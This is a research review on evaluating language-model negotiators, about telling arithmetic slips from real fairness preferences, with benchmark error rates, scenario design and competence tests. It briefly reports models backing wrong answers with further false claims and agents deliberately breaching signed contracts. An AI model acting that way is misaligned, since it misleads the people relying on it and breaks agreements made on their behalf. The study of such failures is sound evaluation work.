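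The first person now looks either utilitarian or greedy, even though the rule it means to follow supports the allocation it is refusing. It can correctly argue, as a utilitarian would, that the third good is worth 35 to it and only 25 to the second person. It also stands to gain 35 points from its mistake.

With indivisible goods, an evaluator can distinguish the error of leaving out the outside options from an equal split. With money, the two always give the same answer, but here the error gives 80 and 40. A demand for the first and third goods is therefore evidence against an equal split, though it could come from either the error or the utilitarian rule.

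If the second person had made the slip instead, they would have given up the third good, and the two would have agreed on 80 and 40. In the money example, if only A leaves out the outside options, A asks for $60 and B asks for $50, which leaves $10 unclaimed. If both leave them out, they agree on $60 each and appear to share a belief in equal splits. A slip tends to cause a dispute only when it favours the agent that made it. An evaluator who studies only failed negotiations will therefore see mostly slips that look self-serving, even if agents err just as often against their own interests.

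Zhu and colleagues analysed 3,270 deals that benefited both sides. When one agent calculated its own payoff more accurately than the other, this had no measurable effect on how they shared the gains. The analysis excluded failed talks, so it doesn't show whether errors favour either side in those.

### How conversation hardens a wrong figure

A model can attach the name of a fairness rule to a mistake even when it isn't negotiating with anyone. In an example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o had to divide four goods among three people and announced a "Max-Min Fair Allocation", another name for the egalitarian answer. It gave each person one good, for values of 47, 48 and 20. It then gave the last good to the person with 47 because it wrongly identified that person as the one with less. The final values were 52, 48 and 20.

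Someone who saw only these numbers might think GPT-4o didn't mind inequality, even though its explanation sounded egalitarian. Giving the last good to the person with 20 would have produced 47, 48 and 43. That still isn't the egalitarian allocation, because another one leaves nobody below 45. GPT-4o therefore made a comparison error while using a method that couldn't reliably find the allocation it had named.

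A model that has stated a wrong answer may then defend it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often got wrong, and found that the models supported their wrong answers with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. These models are old and were answering factual questions, so the percentages are weak evidence about current negotiators. But the experiment shows that a model can defend a claim in one context and reject it in another.

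In a negotiation, the counterpart's reply may make an error look even more like a disagreement about fairness. In a constructed example, B means to apply the Nash rule but leaves out the outside options, so it proposes $60 each and adds that an even division is fair to both. A, which has correctly worked out $70 for itself, replies that an even division ignores the $30 it would be giving up. B answers that A shouldn't get more just because it has a better alternative.

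A's $30 does count under the rule B set out to apply, but both replies are reasonable arguments about fairness, so a reader would conclude that B believes in the equal split. A responded to the word "fair" without asking how B had arrived at $60, and this gave B a principle to defend. By the last message B may be arguing for an equal split in earnest, although it began with a miscalculation. The evaluator should therefore find where the $60 first appeared and check whether B had any argument for it then.

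The published transcripts contain similar language, though none of the quoted exchanges shows this whole sequence. In one round from *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, an agent writes "I agree to 5/5 this round to keep things fair", and its partner also proposes 5/5 "for fairness". Neither message mentions what five units would earn. A judge model found appeals to fairness in 17.4 per cent of the game's rounds. It had instructions to record them even if the proposal was suboptimal or insincere, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents follow a fairness rule.

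In another round, an agent wants six of the ten units of stone. Its partner replies that it also needs six, to run a project twice for 18 points. The first agent suggests "a middle ground" of five each, and the partner calls this reasonable. If two runs take six units, five are enough for only one run. The partner had already said it needed six, but neither agent returned to that figure after the first offered a compromise.

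*Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) provides weaker evidence. In its experiments, one agent proposes how to split ten tokens and another comments on the proposal. In one comment, the agent complains that the proposal "lacks a clear justification" and that its tone is disrespectful. In another, it suggests a politer version that justifies an equal split by citing equal contributions. An agent that wanted approval could easily add such a sentence to a wrong figure. However, the framework is designed to assess tone and explanation, so comments about them are expected. In one comment on a 6/4 split, the agent does ask for a more detailed breakdown of how the tasks lead to the proposed numbers.

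Agents can also correct a wrong figure before they argue over principles. In a third round from the resource game, an agent proposed a division that assumed its partner's project needed two gold and three wood. The partner replied that there might be "some confusion about project requirements", explained that the project needed one gold and six wood, and proposed a division based on those numbers. The first agent accepted, which gave them the best joint outcome available.

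## How often models get the figures wrong

Published error rates for language models in negotiation range from zero to about 95 per cent. Most of that variation comes from differences between models, but the prompt and the definition of an error also matter. To estimate the chance that a $60 demand came from an error, an evaluator needs the error rate of a similar model doing a similar calculation.

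### Adding up one's own payoff

The clearest figures come from PieArena, a benchmark of business-school exercises. In its two multi-issue exercises, a job offer and a licensing deal, each agent has a private scoring rule for calculating its payoff from the contract terms. Zhu and colleagues define computation accuracy as how often an agent's closing report of its own payoff is exactly right. They don't measure it in the single-issue exercise, where agents negotiate only a price and have almost nothing to add up.

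Each of the 13 models met every other model six times in each role, for 288 multi-issue negotiations per model. The models then repeated the schedule with a scaffold, extra software that prompts the model in stages. Before each message, the model summarised the offers so far and guessed the counterpart's priorities in one stage, and planned its next move in another.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with scaffold | Talks ending in a deal, no scaffold |
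|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 83.5% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 91.6% | 95.5% |
| Grok-4 | 93.5% | 95.7% | 90.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.0% | 81.0% | 94.1% |
| Grok-3 Mini | 80.6% | 62.5% | 91.0% |
| Grok-4.1 Fast | 80.0% | 73.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 56.8% | 93.8% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 44.8% | 33.0% | 79.9% |
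| Grok-3 | 15.3% | 14.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 7.3% | 80.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 5.0% | 96.5% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the jumps from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 and from Grok-3 to Grok-4 as generational, but age can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini carry version dates two days apart in April 2025, yet GPT-4.1 scored 5.4 per cent and o4-mini scored 95.8. The likelier cause is that o4-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, and GPT-4.1 isn't. Grok-3 and the smaller Grok-3 Mini, a reasoning model, differ in the same way.

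An older study, *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024), points to the same cause. The researchers gave models transcripts of people bargaining and asked questions about them from one party's point of view. GPT-4 averaged 81 per cent on questions about the starting position, such as the number of items and the most points the party could get, although a simple program could have read every answer off the prompt. It averaged 65 per cent on questions about the final deal, which a human expert would answer almost perfectly.

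In one set of those transcripts, campers divide food, water and firewood. A camper who values them at 5, 4 and 3 points per unit and gets two units of food and one of water has 14 points. GPT-4 described the agreed division correctly 66 per cent of the time but gave the right total only 8 per cent of the time. When Kwon and colleagues prompted it to reason step by step, its accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent on the arithmetic tasks they tried.

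They also found that as models read more of the conversation, they got worse at recalling their own priorities but better at guessing the other party's. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the model giving more weight to recent text than to instructions at the start. GPT-4 is obsolete, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. But an agent that reads its $30 outside option correctly at the start could still recall it incorrectly by the tenth message, and testing it only before the negotiation would not reveal the error.

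Scaffolds may cause errors for a similar reason. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 80.0 to 56.8 per cent with the planning software, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the extra notes give the model more to handle when it makes a decision. The scores of the most accurate models hardly changed.

The same software often improved the bargaining. With it, Grok-3 rose from third to first among the 13 models by share of the surplus won in the multi-issue exercises, although its accuracy stayed at about 15 per cent. Without the software, o4-mini ranked last on the same measure despite getting 95.8 per cent of its totals right. A model's negotiation ranking therefore can't replace checking its arithmetic.

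Less accurate models don't clearly close fewer deals either. ERNIE 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were inaccurate and closed only about 80 per cent of their talks, but GPT-4.1 was the least accurate and closed 96.5 per cent. Across the 13 models, the correlation between accuracy and deal rate is about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

GPT-4.1 misreported its payoff in about 95 per cent of cases, yet only about 3 per cent of its multi-issue deals (about 10 per cent with the scaffold) gave it less than its outside option. One reason may be that a report counts as wrong whether it is one point out or thousands. Many of the wrong totals might not have changed a demand.

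On the other hand, the table leaves out many of the weakest models. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept the 232 that responded reliably. They then ran each model against a copy of itself six times in an exercise where no deal could satisfy both sides, and ruled out 83 models whose copies agreed to a deal at least once. Of the remaining 149, only 20 completed six runs of a multi-issue exercise with matching terms, no broken constraints and both sides better off than with no deal. Some of the models that failed may have been too agreeable rather than bad at arithmetic. Even so, a small, cheap model will probably do worse than most of the models in the table.

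### Offers below the proposer's own minimum

A 2024 benchmark by Abdelnabi and colleagues, based on an exercise for teaching negotiation, provides a different measure. Six parties negotiate five issues concerning a planned sports complex, with 720 possible deals. Each party has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it needs. A "wrong deal" is a proposal that scores below the proposer's own minimum. In the original study, wrong deals made up 1.4 per cent of GPT-4's proposals, 19 per cent of GPT-3.5's, and between 4 and 16 per cent for the other models.

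Two teams have since rerun the benchmark with other models: García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, and Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*. Their rates differ greatly for some of the models they both tested.

| Model | Wrong deals, 2025 rerun | Wrong deals, 2026 rerun |
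|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11.2% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Phi-4 | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.2% | 11.2% |

The prompt probably explains part of the gap. García and colleagues tested six versions of it with GPT-4o mini. The rate of wrong deals was 1.9 to 2.7 per cent with the three versions that told the model to work out what earlier proposals were worth to it, and 8.9 to 11.2 per cent with the three that left out this step. The figure for GPT-4o mini in the 2025 column comes from a version without the step. The 2026 team also changed the code and compressed the larger models to save memory, which may have contributed to the gap.

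Adding the step didn't produce more agreements. The prompt with the most wrong deals led to an acceptable final deal in eight of ten games without the step and seven of ten with it. With so few games, that difference means little, but it fits the earlier point that mistakes against an agent's own interest can make agreement easier.

An agent that proposes a deal below its own minimum score hasn't necessarily miscalculated. The instructions encourage compromise, so it may concede too much on purpose. The lead negotiator also earns a 10-point bonus if all six parties accept its final deal, so proposing one slightly below its minimum can be a reasonable gamble. Conversely, an agent that adds up its score incorrectly but stays above its minimum isn't counted as wrong.

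García and colleagues also had the lead negotiator propose a deal without talking to anyone. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 32B made no wrong deals in this solo version, compared with 11.2 and 9.2 per cent in the six-party game. Conversation may have caused the errors, but the solo version tested only one of the six roles, and the other five may be harder.

The smallest models still made frequent errors when they reasoned in steps. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made wrong deals 48 per cent of the time in the 2025 rerun, compared with 0.2 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter version in the 2026 rerun. The two studies differ in other ways, but a gap that large suggests that size still affects the error rate.

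Both teams also found errors in the original code. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the scoring script lowered the lead negotiator's minimum by 10 points whether or not the bonus applied. The script also judged an earlier deal if the lead negotiator's last message contained no readable one. Both errors could make models look more successful than they were.

A third fault affected the negotiation itself. When a model left out the required formatting marks, the program showed that model's private notes to the other parties. This caused most leaks of confidential information in the team's own runs, and it mainly hurt smaller models, which often got the format wrong.

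The two teams disagree on how many of the 720 deals in the basic game are acceptable. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues count 55, while García and colleagues count 77 after fixing what they considered a bug in the original analysis. When an agent's figure doesn't match the benchmark's, the benchmark may therefore be wrong.

### Newer models and longer contracts

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol), all with high reasoning settings. In the paper's ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary language. The contract must state a price for each dish, the quantities for five deliveries and the amounts of six payments. A language model converts each proposal into a table of numbers. Ordinary code then checks whether the stated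 totals and payments add up, whether the customer can afford them, and whether the caterer could store and produce what it promises.

The models made 1,403 formal proposals in 162 negotiations. The code flagged 45 proposals (3.2 per cent) as internally inconsistent and 160 as over the customer's budget; five were both. Of the 159 contracts the customer accepted, four (2.5 per cent) had arithmetic inconsistencies and none was over budget.

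Most of the over-budget proposals probably weren't arithmetic errors, because the customer's budget is private and a caterer can ask for more than the customer has without miscalculating. Depending on the model, between 69 and 89 per cent of the caterers' proposals were feasible, compared with between 96.5 and 99.3 per cent of the customers'. Customers know their own budget, so their failure rate of roughly 1 to 3.5 per cent better indicates how often these models get such figures wrong.

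Accepted contracts may still give too low an estimate for failed talks. A counterpart can reject a proposal because of a mistake, or correct it before signing. Suppose 5 per cent of negotiations contain a mistaken demand, and that talks fail 40 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. Out of 1,000 negotiations:

| | End in agreement | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
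| With a mistaken demand | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Without one | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Share with a mistake | 3.4% | 17.4% | 5% |

An evaluator who took the error rate from the agreements would underestimate the rate among failed negotiations by a factor of five. These numbers are invented, and ContractSim can't provide real ones because only three of its 162 negotiations ended without a contract. But its proposals and accepted contracts had similar rates of internal inconsistency, so customers weren't filtering out many of those errors.

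The check also covers only the figures in the contract, so it can miss errors in private estimates. In one of the two most uncertain versions of the game, the ingredients for a pizza cost the caterer $6 on average, but each delivery contains between half and all of what the caterer paid for. On average three quarters arrives, which raises the cost to about $8 per pizza, before any spoilage. The customer values a pizza at $12, so a price of $10 would give both sides equal gains. A caterer that forgot to account for missing ingredients would calculate that price as $9. It would then gain about $1 per pizza while the customer gained $3, and every total in the contract could still be correct.

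The results suggest that models find estimates like this harder than totals. Sajja and colleagues calculate that 15 per cent of the accepted contracts weren't expected to benefit both parties, even if both kept to the terms. Uncertainty was the main cause. In the four versions of the game with little or no uncertainty, every pairing of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides on average. Only three of the nine pairings did so in one of the two most uncertain versions, and seven in the other.

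Missing information may explain some of these bad contracts, since the customer doesn't know how likely shortages and spoilage are. It can't explain all of them, because Sajja and colleagues built a simple negotiating program that worked with the same information hidden. It estimated the caterer's profit from average ingredient prices and lowered its demands as the deadline approached. The program found contracts that benefited both sides even in the most uncertain conditions, and the models' deals were generally worse.

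Sajja and colleagues also found that agents often broke their contracts after signing. In a preliminary analysis, they used a language model to help judge from the agents' reasoning whether each breach was deliberate. They classed 94 per cent of customers' breaches as deliberate but only 56 per cent of caterers'. The customer only has to decide how much to pay, while the caterer has to plan purchases around changing prices and short deliveries. Accidental breaches seem to be more common in the role with the harder calculation, so an evaluator may need a separate error rate for each role.

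### From a correct total to a fair split

Strong reasoning models now rarely get simple totals wrong, but an agent can add up its own payoff correctly and still fail to work out a fair split. To report its payoff, the agent looks up each agreed term in its own scoring rule and adds the results. To find the Nash split, it also needs both outside options and the counterpart's payoffs, which it may have to guess, and must compare possible deals. The job-offer exercise in PieArena has seven issues, so if each had four options, there would be 4⁷ = 16,384 possible contracts. GPT-5.2's perfect score comes from valuing one contract after the talks ended, so it doesn't show that the model could find the fairest one.

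An evaluator can use the measured rates as a rough starting point. If each of two agents independently gets its total wrong with probability *e*, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *e*)².

| Both agents are | Error rate for one agent | At least one error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the scaffold | 43.2% | 67.7% |
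| GPT-4.1 | 94.6% | 99.7% |

Two copies of one model may get the same contracts wrong, in which case the chance that at least one of them errs is lower than if their errors were independent. Many of these errors will also be too small to affect a demand. Error rates could be higher for calculating a fair split, which takes more steps.

The error rate must be measured on the complete system that will negotiate, including its prompt and any planning software. Companies still deploy small models to save money and add scaffolds to larger ones. An evaluator who tested only the bare model would have expected an error in about a third of negotiations between two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, but the scaffolded version would have made one in about two thirds.

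## Designing scenarios and testing each agent alone

Before the negotiation starts, the evaluator can take two steps that make it easier to judge whether a particular demand for $60 came from an error. One is to choose payoffs for which different explanations predict different demands, and the other is to check that each agent can solve the division problem alone. Even a well-measured error rate can't show whether any one demand was an error.

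### Choosing payoffs that separate the explanations

The running example is a poor test because B's demand for $60 fits both an equal split and the ratio slip when A and B share $120 and have contributed $40 and $20. Changing the contributions to $48 and $12 distinguishes the two. B now contributes a quarter as much as A, so the slip leads it to ask for a quarter of the money, or $30, while an equal split still gives it $60.

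The new contributions create another problem, because a split in proportion to the outside options ($30 for A and $10 for B) also gives B $30. Lowering A's outside option to $20 fixes this.

| How B arrives at its demand | Contributions $40 and $20 | Contributions $48 and $12 | $48 and $12, with A's outside option at $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split, by contributions | $40 | $24 | $24 |
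| Proportional division of the surplus only | $36.67 | $26 | $28 |
| Proportional split, by outside options | $30 | $30 | $40 |
| Nash split | $50 | $50 | $55 |
| Slip: reading the ratio of contributions as a share | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Slip: Nash split without adding back B's outside option | $40 | $40 | $45 |
| Slip: Nash split with the outside options swapped | $70 | $70 | $65 |
| Slip: Nash split with the outside options left out | $60 | $60 | $60 |
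| Equal split | $60 | $60 | $60 |

In the last column, only the bottom two rows still coincide. The closest other demands are $28 and $30, so the tolerance for a match must be less than $1. An evaluator can automate the search by listing the rules and likely slips, computing what each one gives both parties, and trying different payoffs until as few results as possible coincide. The search will still miss some combinations of slips. In the last column, for example, an agent that divides by outside options and also misreads their 2:1 ratio as one half would ask for $60.

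Even in this scenario, a random whole-dollar demand between $20 and $70 would match one of the five rules' answers about one time in 10. Random demands in two such scenarios would both match the same rule only about one time in 500, so a few well-separated scenarios are more useful than many repetitions of one.

The bottom two rows both always give half the total, so no ordinary choice of outside options separates them. If A's outside option is above $60, an equal split would leave A worse off than no deal. An agent that had read the figures should notice this, but one firmly committed to equal splits might ask for $60 anyway. Indivisible goods do separate the two rows, as the three-good example showed, although the slip then looks like the utilitarian rule.

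The evaluator therefore has to question the agent, for example by asking how much better off each party would be with $60 than with no deal. If A's outside option is $20 and B's is $10, the correct answer is $40 for A and $50 for B. An agent that answers $60 for each has left out the outside options. An agent that answers correctly and still thinks $60 each is fair at least knows that B gains more. The evaluator should put the question to a separate copy of the agent, because the question may remind the agent of the outside options and change its later demands.

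### Four questions for an agent on its own

That question belongs in a longer solo test that starts with reading questions and ends with fairness questions. The answers below are for the scenario in the last column.

| Question | Correct answer | Likely cause of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does each party get if there is no deal? | $20 and $10 | Misreading |
| How much does each gain over no deal if A gets $70 and B gets $50? | $50 and $40 | Bad arithmetic, or leaving out the outside options |
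| Which *x* and *y* that add up to 120 maximise (*x* − 20)(*y* − 10)? | 65 and 55 | Failure to find the best division |
| Which division is fair? | None | Not applicable |

The evaluator should repeat the third question for every rule that could explain a demand. If an agent can't compute the Nash split when given the formula, its failure to ask for that split in a negotiation isn't evidence of whether it would approve of the split.

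Experimental economists routinely check that people understand a game before interpreting how they play it. Researchers who run the same games on language models mostly skip this step. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published studies and found that nearly all had neither worked examples nor questions to test understanding. They suspect that the researchers thought the tasks too simple to need them. That assumption may hold for dividing ten tokens, but it is risky for a contract with seven issues.

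The wording of the third question matters because a question that asks for "the fair Nash split" could get an answer that is part calculation and part opinion. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) recommend that, to make a model follow a particular fairness criterion, the prompt state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", since the word leads the model to mix the criterion with its own ideas of what is fair. When told to be fair, several of the models they tested tended to raise the total benefit instead of distributing it equally. *Don't Try This at Home*, also by Cookson and colleagues, separately assesses what models consider fair and how well they reason about fair division.

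The fourth question needs equal care because the information shown with it can change the answer. Han and colleagues asked models and people whether their share of ten items was acceptable. When the contents of the other three shares were also shown, GPT-5.6-Terra's acceptance rate fell from 33 to 19 per cent, while people's rose from 80 to 86 per cent. The advanced reasoning models sometimes saw another share that they would have preferred. To predict what an agent will think fair in a negotiation, an evaluator should give it the same role and exactly the information it will have there.

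### Finding a fair division and recognising one

An agent may answer the fourth question with a division it would not choose if it could see the alternatives. The best evidence for this comes from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, by Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna. They took ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire for human respondents and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. Each problem involved two or three people and up to six goods, and three also included money. Each model usually acted as an outsider and could throw goods away. They gave each model every problem 100 times, asking for the fairest allocation and telling it that there were no correct answers.

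In one problem, three people value four goods as follows. The bold figures mark an allocation that gives everyone exactly 45.

| | First good | Second good | Third good | Fourth good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | **45** |
| Person 2 | **25** | **20** | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | **45** | 52 |

About a third of the human respondents proposed this allocation. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. Someone who saw only these answers would conclude that the models have no preference for equality.

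For five problems, Hosseini and Khanna then gave the models a menu of four or five finished allocations, most of them taken from the most popular human answers, and asked which was fairest. GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal allocation in more than 60 per cent of its responses to each problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in more than 70 per cent for all but one. In the problem above, both chose it more than 80 per cent of the time.

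The likely explanation is that GPT-4o and Claude failed to find the equal allocation when they had to construct one. There are 4⁴ = 256 ways to hand out or discard the four goods, and the equal allocation gives nobody their favourite. A model that starts by giving people what they value most will never reach it. It would give the first good to Person 1, the third to Person 2 and the fourth to Person 3, then the remaining good to Person 2, who values it most. This produces 48, 60 and 52, the most common answer from both GPT-4o (43 per cent) and Claude (57 per cent). Giving every good to whoever values it most produces 48, 20 and 97, Llama's most common answer.

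The models' own explanations fit this account. Hosseini and Khanna report that the models often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly. The models also made wrong comparisons, as in the earlier GPT-4o example, and sometimes described one objective while pursuing another.

A stronger test removes preference by giving the models a specific goal. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to find the allocation that everyone valued equally or, in a separate condition, the one with the highest total value. The table shows how often the two models that favored equality when choosing from a menu succeeded.

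| Problem | GPT-4o, equal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equal | GPT-4o, highest total | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three goods, two people | 16% | 12% | 88% | 100% |
| Four goods, three people | 13% | 6% | 39% | 96% |
| Three goods and money, three people | 37% | 2% | 37% | 98% |

Claude could follow an instruction about the outcome, since it nearly always found the highest total. Finding that total takes no search, only giving each good to the person who values it most. Finding an equal allocation requires comparing whole allocations, and Claude nearly always failed at it. Both models failed most of the time even on the smallest problem, which had only 27 possible allocations. In a problem with six goods, GPT-4o found the equal allocation in 3 per cent of attempts and Claude in none.

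The persona results support the same conclusion. When the researchers told the models that they cared about a particular fairness notion, GPT-4o produced the equal allocation in about 17 per cent of responses, and the other three models hardly ever did. If the models had merely lacked a preference for equality, giving them one should have helped more. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in economic games, where an assigned persona changed the preferences models showed but not how consistently they acted on them.

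Answers that depend on irrelevant details are another sign of a faulty search. When Gemini had to answer in a fixed format, it gave the same allocation in 99 of 100 attempts at the six-good problem. After the researchers reordered the goods in the prompt, it gave that allocation only seven times. The order of a list shouldn't affect a belief about fairness, but it could easily affect a method that hands out goods in turn. The fixed format, which asked for a recipient for each good, may also have encouraged the models to work through the goods one by one. It changed Claude's most common answer in seven of the ten problems. An evaluator should therefore let the agent answer freely and extract the allocation with a second prompt, as Hosseini and Khanna did in their main experiments.

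### What a menu can suggest

A menu also changes the question, because it removes most of the 256 allocations and shows the equal one to a model that might not otherwise have used equality as a criterion. The options listed only who got which goods, so the model still had to add up the values. Once it had, 45, 45 and 45 would stand out next to 48, 20 and 97.

This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o and Claude. When Hosseini and Khanna offered the models a menu with no equal allocation, GPT-4o chose the least unequal option in 89 per cent of responses to a four-good problem, and Claude did so in 73 per cent. In a problem with money, the figures were 53 and 43 per cent. Both models responded to the size of the inequality, though less reliably in the problem with money.

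The information in a menu can strongly affect which option a model chooses. Llama chose the equal allocation in less than 1 per cent of responses to the plain menus. When the researchers added the payoffs and explained properties such as "equitable" or "envy-free", it became Llama's most common choice in four of the five problems. The researchers suspect that Llama was reacting to the keywords. Adding only the percentage of people who had chosen each option changed the most common choice of Llama, Gemini and Claude in two problems.

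Wang and colleagues found that replacing open answers with multiple-choice ones significantly changed the responses of all four models they tested in about half of the games. It also made the two smallest models less consistent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) examined choices that models had to state in a single token, before any reasoning. Models could be coherent about the economic content of a choice and still be influenced by features that make no economic difference. An evaluator should therefore shuffle the menu, leave out labels and explanations, and include the divisions that common mistakes would produce. In the money scenario, an agent that means to apply the Nash rule but ignores the outside options can then pick $60 from the menu, the same amount it would otherwise have demanded.

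The evaluator learns most by comparing three versions of each problem. In one the agent proposes a fair division, in another it chooses one from a menu, and in the third it computes the division that a stated rule requires. If the agent picks the equal allocation from the menu but can't construct it when told to, its own proposals are weak evidence that it rejects equality. If it can construct the equal allocation and still prefers another, it is probably following a different rule. Gemini's results are harder to interpret. It seldom found the equal allocation even when told to, but it also rejected it on the menu, usually in favour of the allocation with the highest total. Its proposals may have reflected both a real preference for other allocations and an inability to find the equal one.

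Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison on recent models. Han, Hosseini, Khanna and colleagues come closest, but their models only judge or swap finished bundles and never construct an allocation. When a swap would leave both parties no worse off, every model took it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people took it less than half the time. This suggests newer models can compare a handful of options well, as GPT-4o could. A current reasoning model could also list all 256 allocations, so the failure rates from 2024 are weak evidence of how it would perform. The same weakness could return in a negotiation with thousands of possible contracts, or in a small model that has to answer quickly.

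### Setting a competence floor

An evaluator still has to decide how well an agent must do on the calculations before its choices count as evidence of what it thinks is fair. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) builds this decision into a test of how models trade efficiency against equality. It reports three numbers for each model, which measure how it tends to make that trade-off, how stable that tendency is, and how well it can pursue each goal when given only that goal.

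In each of 30 rounds, the model assigns four tasks of different sizes to four workers. A worker's pay depends only on task size, but the company's revenue from each task is its size multiplied by the worker's productivity, which is 1, 7, 13 or 19. Giving the large tasks to the productive workers raises revenue but makes pay unequal. The researchers prompt the model to maximise revenue and minimise differences in total pay, without specifying how to weight the two goals. They chose the numbers so that equal pay costs the company about 30 per cent of its maximum revenue. Each model plays 18 versions of this scenario.

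To score the tendency, Fish and colleagues treat each result as a point with two coordinates, the revenue and the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid worker. If *E* is the point for the most equal assignment, *F* the point for the highest revenue and *P* the model's result, the score is

(*P* − *E*) · (*F* − *E*) / |*F* − *E*|²

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. This measures how far the model has moved along the line from equality (0) to efficiency (1). Reliability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across runs.

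For competence, the model plays each version twice more, once with revenue as its only goal and once with equal pay as its only goal. The revenue score is the revenue it earns divided by the highest possible revenue. The equality score is 1 minus the pay gap divided by the largest possible gap. Competence is the average of the two scores.

The table shows a selection of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested. The last row is a rough estimate of the score a player would get by assigning tasks at random.

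| Model | Tendency (0 = equality, 1 = efficiency) | Reliability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Random assignment | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.74 |

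The random player has almost the same tendency and reliability as Claude 4 Sonnet, so without the competence column it would look consistently egalitarian. Equal pay gives each worker tasks with a total size of 1,800, for a revenue of (1 + 7 + 13 + 19) × 1,800 = 72,000. Random assignment also gives each worker 1,800 on average, so its average revenue is the same. Revenue dominates the score because its range is several times larger than that of the pay gap. A model that can't work out which workers are productive will therefore tend to look egalitarian.

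Every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro had a competence of at least 0.90, and 12 of the 16 had a reliability of at least 0.80. GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku were among the four less reliable models, despite being highly competent. Claude 4.1 Opus scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8 in every run, so it switched between two quite different policies, which its average of 0.19 obscures. An agent like that might argue for equality in one negotiation and efficiency in the next, without making a mistake in either.

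### Applying the floor to a negotiation

A floor has to be higher than the score a player could reach by guessing or by a crude method. In EconEvals, random play would score about 0.74, slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, and simple programs that make the best immediate assignment in each round score above 0.90. A floor of 0.95 might be sensible for this task.

The floor should also apply to each rule separately. A model with a perfect revenue score and an equality score of 0.80 would average 0.90, but its preference for revenue might only show that it was bad at equalising pay. In the $120 scenario, the evaluator would require an agent to compute the equal, proportional and Nash splits, each on its own set of problems with new numbers. Since code can check these answers exactly, the score can be the share the agent gets right.

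A short test can't show that an agent meets a strict minimum accuracy. If an agent gets 20 problems right in a row, the evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 14 per cent. Getting that bound below 5 per cent takes 59 correct answers in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The problems are easy to generate, so a test of that length is rarely impractical.

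Another part of EconEvals shows how to make the problems harder to pass by luck. It tests patience by offering a model $100 now or a larger sum later. To measure competence, Fish and colleagues tell the model which interest rate to use and then offer the later sums closest to the break-even point on either side. An evaluator could likewise give the agent two divisions a dollar or two apart and ask which is closer to the Nash split. An agent with only a rough sense that A should get more would fail.

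When an agent falls below the floor for a rule, the evaluator can simplify the scenario, retest the agent with a calculator, or keep the scenario and draw no conclusions about that rule. If B can't compute the Nash split, its demand for $60 isn't evidence that it prefers an equal split to a Nash one. The evaluator can also keep only the scenarios that both agents solve alone, but should report that the remaining negotiations will contain fewer errors than the agents would make in ordinary use.

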